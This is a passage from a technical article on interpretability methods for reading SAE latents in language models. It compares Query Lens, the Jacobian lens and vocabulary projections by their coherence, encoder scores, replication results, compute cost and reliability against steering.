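At layer 7, the simpler version keeps 37 paths out of about 69 billion and scores the same as the full method. Its average over the four layers is 11.7%, compared with 10.9% for the full method and 9.6% for the projection. Longer paths multiply the responses of several blocks, and each response varies between texts. In this model, the extra noise cancelled any benefit from including the longer paths.

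Choosing the best of the three readouts for each latent would raise the scores by another one to three percentage points, to about 21% at layer 22. That choice can't be made in practice because it requires knowing the result of steering in advance, so these scores are an upper limit on what the three readouts could achieve in combination.

### Coherence and the encoder side

Query Lens also gives lists with clearer themes. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to rate how well each list centred on one theme, from 0 to 10. For decoder-side lists, the average rose from 4.87 to 5.95 in GPT-2 small, from 4.10 to 5.34 in Gemma 3 270M, from 4.58 to 5.30 in Gemma 3 1B and from 5.06 to 6.96 in Qwen. These ratings do not measure whether the theme is correct. Later blocks may turn many inputs into a few common kinds of output, so a random vector passed through them could also produce a coherent list.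 Ratings for random directions would show how much of the improvement is specific to the latents.

Query Lens improved the encoder side much more. The encoder score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are in the readout's top 25. Multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix gave 7.84% in GPT-2 small and under 2% in the other three models. Query Lens gave 39.32% in GPT-2 small, 21.82% in Gemma 3 270M, 14.14% in Gemma 3 1B and 21.69% in Qwen.

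Some of this gain may come from a change to the final step rather than from including the earlier blocks. In that step, the encoder-side version subtracts the current token's embedding and scales every difference to the same length, while the plain baseline does neither. Applying the new final step to the unmodified encoder vector would separate the two causes.

### How researchers fit the Jacobian lens

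Query Lens repeats its calculation for every latent. The Jacobian lens does the expensive part once and stores the result as a matrix for each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define this matrix as

P̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the residual vector at position t of the chosen layer and h_final(t′) is the final residual vector at position t′. The average covers a thousand texts of 128 tokens, every position t, and every output position t′ from t onwards. In practice, the researchers usually stop one block before the end, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

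Unlike the other readouts, this lens combines a vector's effect on the next token with its effects on many later tokens. In a text of 128 tokens, it covers 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. The vector makes the model more likely to say the words near the top of the list at some point, possibly well after the next token. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically and conclude that its readout mostly reflects predictions over a short horizon.

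The Jacobian lens and Query Lens would give a decoder vector identical scores if they used the same texts, output positions and norm. Multiplication is linear, so averaging P over texts and then applying it to d gives the same vector as applying P to d in each text and averaging the results. The published formula for Query Lens follows the residual vector at one position, so it leaves out effects that attention carries to later positions.

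Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared their Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on whole activation vectors from Claude models. They wrote six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a concept absent from both the prompt and the answer, such as Mars in the example above. The Jacobian lens ranked the hidden concept higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small in two sets and substantial in the other four. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction, at least on the prompts that required several steps of reasoning.

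In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens produced lists as noisy as the logit lens's. The researchers could not tell whether these layers contain nothing that words can express or whether averaging over so many later blocks loses what they do contain. The two lenses agree in the last few layers because few blocks remain before the output.

### Reading SAE latents through the Jacobian lens

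Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the lens to SAE decoder vectors, including those of a million latents halfway through the model. They computed the excess kurtosis of each latent's token scores and compared the distribution with that of random directions with the same covariance. Most studies of the ordinary projection have lacked this control.

One latent, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", has a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of latents. Its top tokens include "limits", "Limit" and "lím", and it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive". The model is usually not about to write "limit" in these texts, so the top tokens indicate the idea that the latent represents rather than the next word.

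The researchers separated latents of this kind from those that produce a word immediately by looking at the texts where each latent is most active. They classed a latent as an output latent if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens more than 10% of the time. This check would work equally well on lists from the ordinary projection.

With the output latents removed, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed the kurtosis cutoff in any layer. Many of the latents that failed seemed to track syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, and their top tokens were unrelated to that role. Including the average effect of later blocks therefore leaves most latents without a readable token list. Some may have important effects that vary too much between texts to survive averaging, and others may have roles that no single word describes.

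The readable latents seem to matter to later layers. The next MLP block amplified the latents with the highest kurtosis much more than random directions, but amplified the half of the dictionary with the lowest kurtosis about as much as random directions. This is evidence that the lens can find latents that later blocks use, but not that the latents' token lists predict the results of steering.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same matrix to rank tokens for directions that represent a chatbot's persona. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses it to train SAEs, so that the dictionary gives more weight to directions with a large effect on the output. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a few directions carried most of that effect. Many latents that overlap slightly with these directions could therefore have similar token lists under the Jacobian lens, so it is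 worth counting how often each token recurs across the dictionary here too.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium found the Jacobian lens clearly worse than the logit lens. It applied both lenses to whole residual vectors from 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction. The logit lens ranked that token higher in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and in the remaining layer the two lenses differed by one rank. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens.

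The first fit used 30 texts, and increasing the number to 150 changed little. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text made more difference, improving the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The logit lens still did better, ranking it between 1st and 43rd.

This result agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that their lens predicted the next token worst of the three, and worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this acceptable, because a lens that shows intermediate steps should not skip to the answer. The GPT-2 test did not use prompts with a known hidden concept, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the paper's main comparison.

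The failure on later tokens is harder to dismiss, since the lens averages over later positions. But a lens can correctly identify the words a vector makes more likely and still predict the next five tokens poorly, because most of those tokens depend on grammar and other parts of the text. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that it fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

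The fit itself may have been poor. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the Jacobians at some positions are large enough to distort the average. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the standard recipe as skipping the first 16 positions of each text. The large improvement from skipping 32 suggests that a few extreme positions strongly influenced the average in GPT-2.

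Larger models have given better results. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher reports reproducing several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and prefers the Jacobian lens to the logit lens in practice. The evidence from a medium-sized model is weaker. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared how many suppressed tokens each lens detected on Minerva-7B. The Jacobian lens found a few more at every depth, but the significance test depended on four cases where only one lens succeeded. The Jacobian lens was the one that succeeded in all four, but if each lens were equally likely to succeed, one lens or the other would do so in all four cases 12.5% of the time.

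None of these comparisons shows which readout is better for SAE latents, because they all used whole activation vectors. A direct test would be to rank tokens for the same decoder vectors with both lenses and check each list against the effects of steering, as Lee and colleagues did for Query Lens.

### Cost and reference text

Which correction takes the least compute depends on how many latents a researcher wants to read. For one latent, Query Lens needs a single pass through the later layers for each reference text. Fitting a Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per text for every entry in the residual stream, or 768 passes in GPT-2 small. But for a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, Query Lens needs about 32,000 passes per text, while the Jacobian lens still takes 768, around 40 times fewer. Those backward passes also give the Jacobian lens matrices for all the earlier layers.

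Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that 10 texts were enough for their lens to beat the other two, and that using more texts brought modest gains. Many researchers don't need to fit a lens themselves, because Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

All the corrected readouts except the complete runs depend on the reference text resembling the text of interest. Lee and colleagues tested this dependence for GPT-2 small by drawing three separate samples from the Pile. Of the tokens that appeared in any of the three decoder-side lists, 89% appeared in all three. The method is therefore stable across random samples of the same collection, but the test does not cover a change of subject, such as from web pages to medical notes.

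Even a large sample may contain few texts in which a given latent is active. The GPT-2 latent for "concept" is active on 0.016% of tokens, or about five in a sample of 32,768. Its Query Lens scores would therefore mostly reflect how later blocks would respond to it in texts where it is not normally active. Using the latent's own activating examples as reference text would fix this, but would require finding them first.

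Averaging also hides differences between contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster and combines the eight with learned weights. Using the eight Jacobians separately would give eight token lists for a latent, which would show whether its effect changes between kinds of text. A list for each cluster or text describes the latent more accurately, but it loses the main convenience of the vocabulary projection, one list for all contexts.

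### Small changes and large ones

Query Lens and the Jacobian lens are first-order approximations, so their lists can differ from the results of steering or ablation. Suppose each unit of a latent's activation directly adds 1 to the logit of token A, and a later neuron adds 2 to the logit of token B for every unit of the latent's activation above 3. In a text where the latent's activation is 1, the first-order effect is 1 for A and 0 for B.

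| Change in activation | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 (ablation) | −1 | 0 |
| From 1 to 4 | +3 | +2 |
| From 1 to 10 | +9 | +14 |

In this text, the first-order readout predicts the effect of ablation exactly. It also ranks the right token first for moderate steering, but it misses the token that rises most under strong steering.

A complete run includes such thresholds, but its result depends on the level chosen for the latent. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, TokenChange did better than the projection in all four models when they set the latent to 10, but in only one when they set it to 1. An activation of 10 may be extreme for one latent and ordinary for another, so no single level suits them all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make latents easier to compare by adjusting the strength until the output changes by a fixed amount.

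### Which readout suits which question?

| Question | Suitable readout |
|---|---|
| Which tokens does the latent promote directly? | Vocabulary projection, at any layer |
| Which tokens does a latent near the output promote overall? | Vocabulary projection, checked by ablation |
| Which tokens does a middle-layer latent tend to promote in general text? | Query Lens, preferably limited to paths through one later block |
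| Which latents in a whole dictionary relate to a nameable concept that may appear later? | Jacobian lens |
| Which tokens activate a latent that has no known examples? | Encoder-side Query Lens |
| What did the latent contribute in a particular text? | Ablation in that text |
| What will steering do? | Steering at the intended strength, on the intended kind of prompt |

The tuned lens is not included here because it is best suited to predicting the model's output from a whole residual vector. If a researcher applies it to a latent's decoder vector anyway, omitting the constant b at least removes the part that is the same for every latent.

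For early latents, none of the fast readouts is reliable enough to use alone. Even Query Lens found only about one steered token in 25 at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B. Its list can provide candidate tokens, and running the model on texts where the latent is active can then show which ones the latent promotes.
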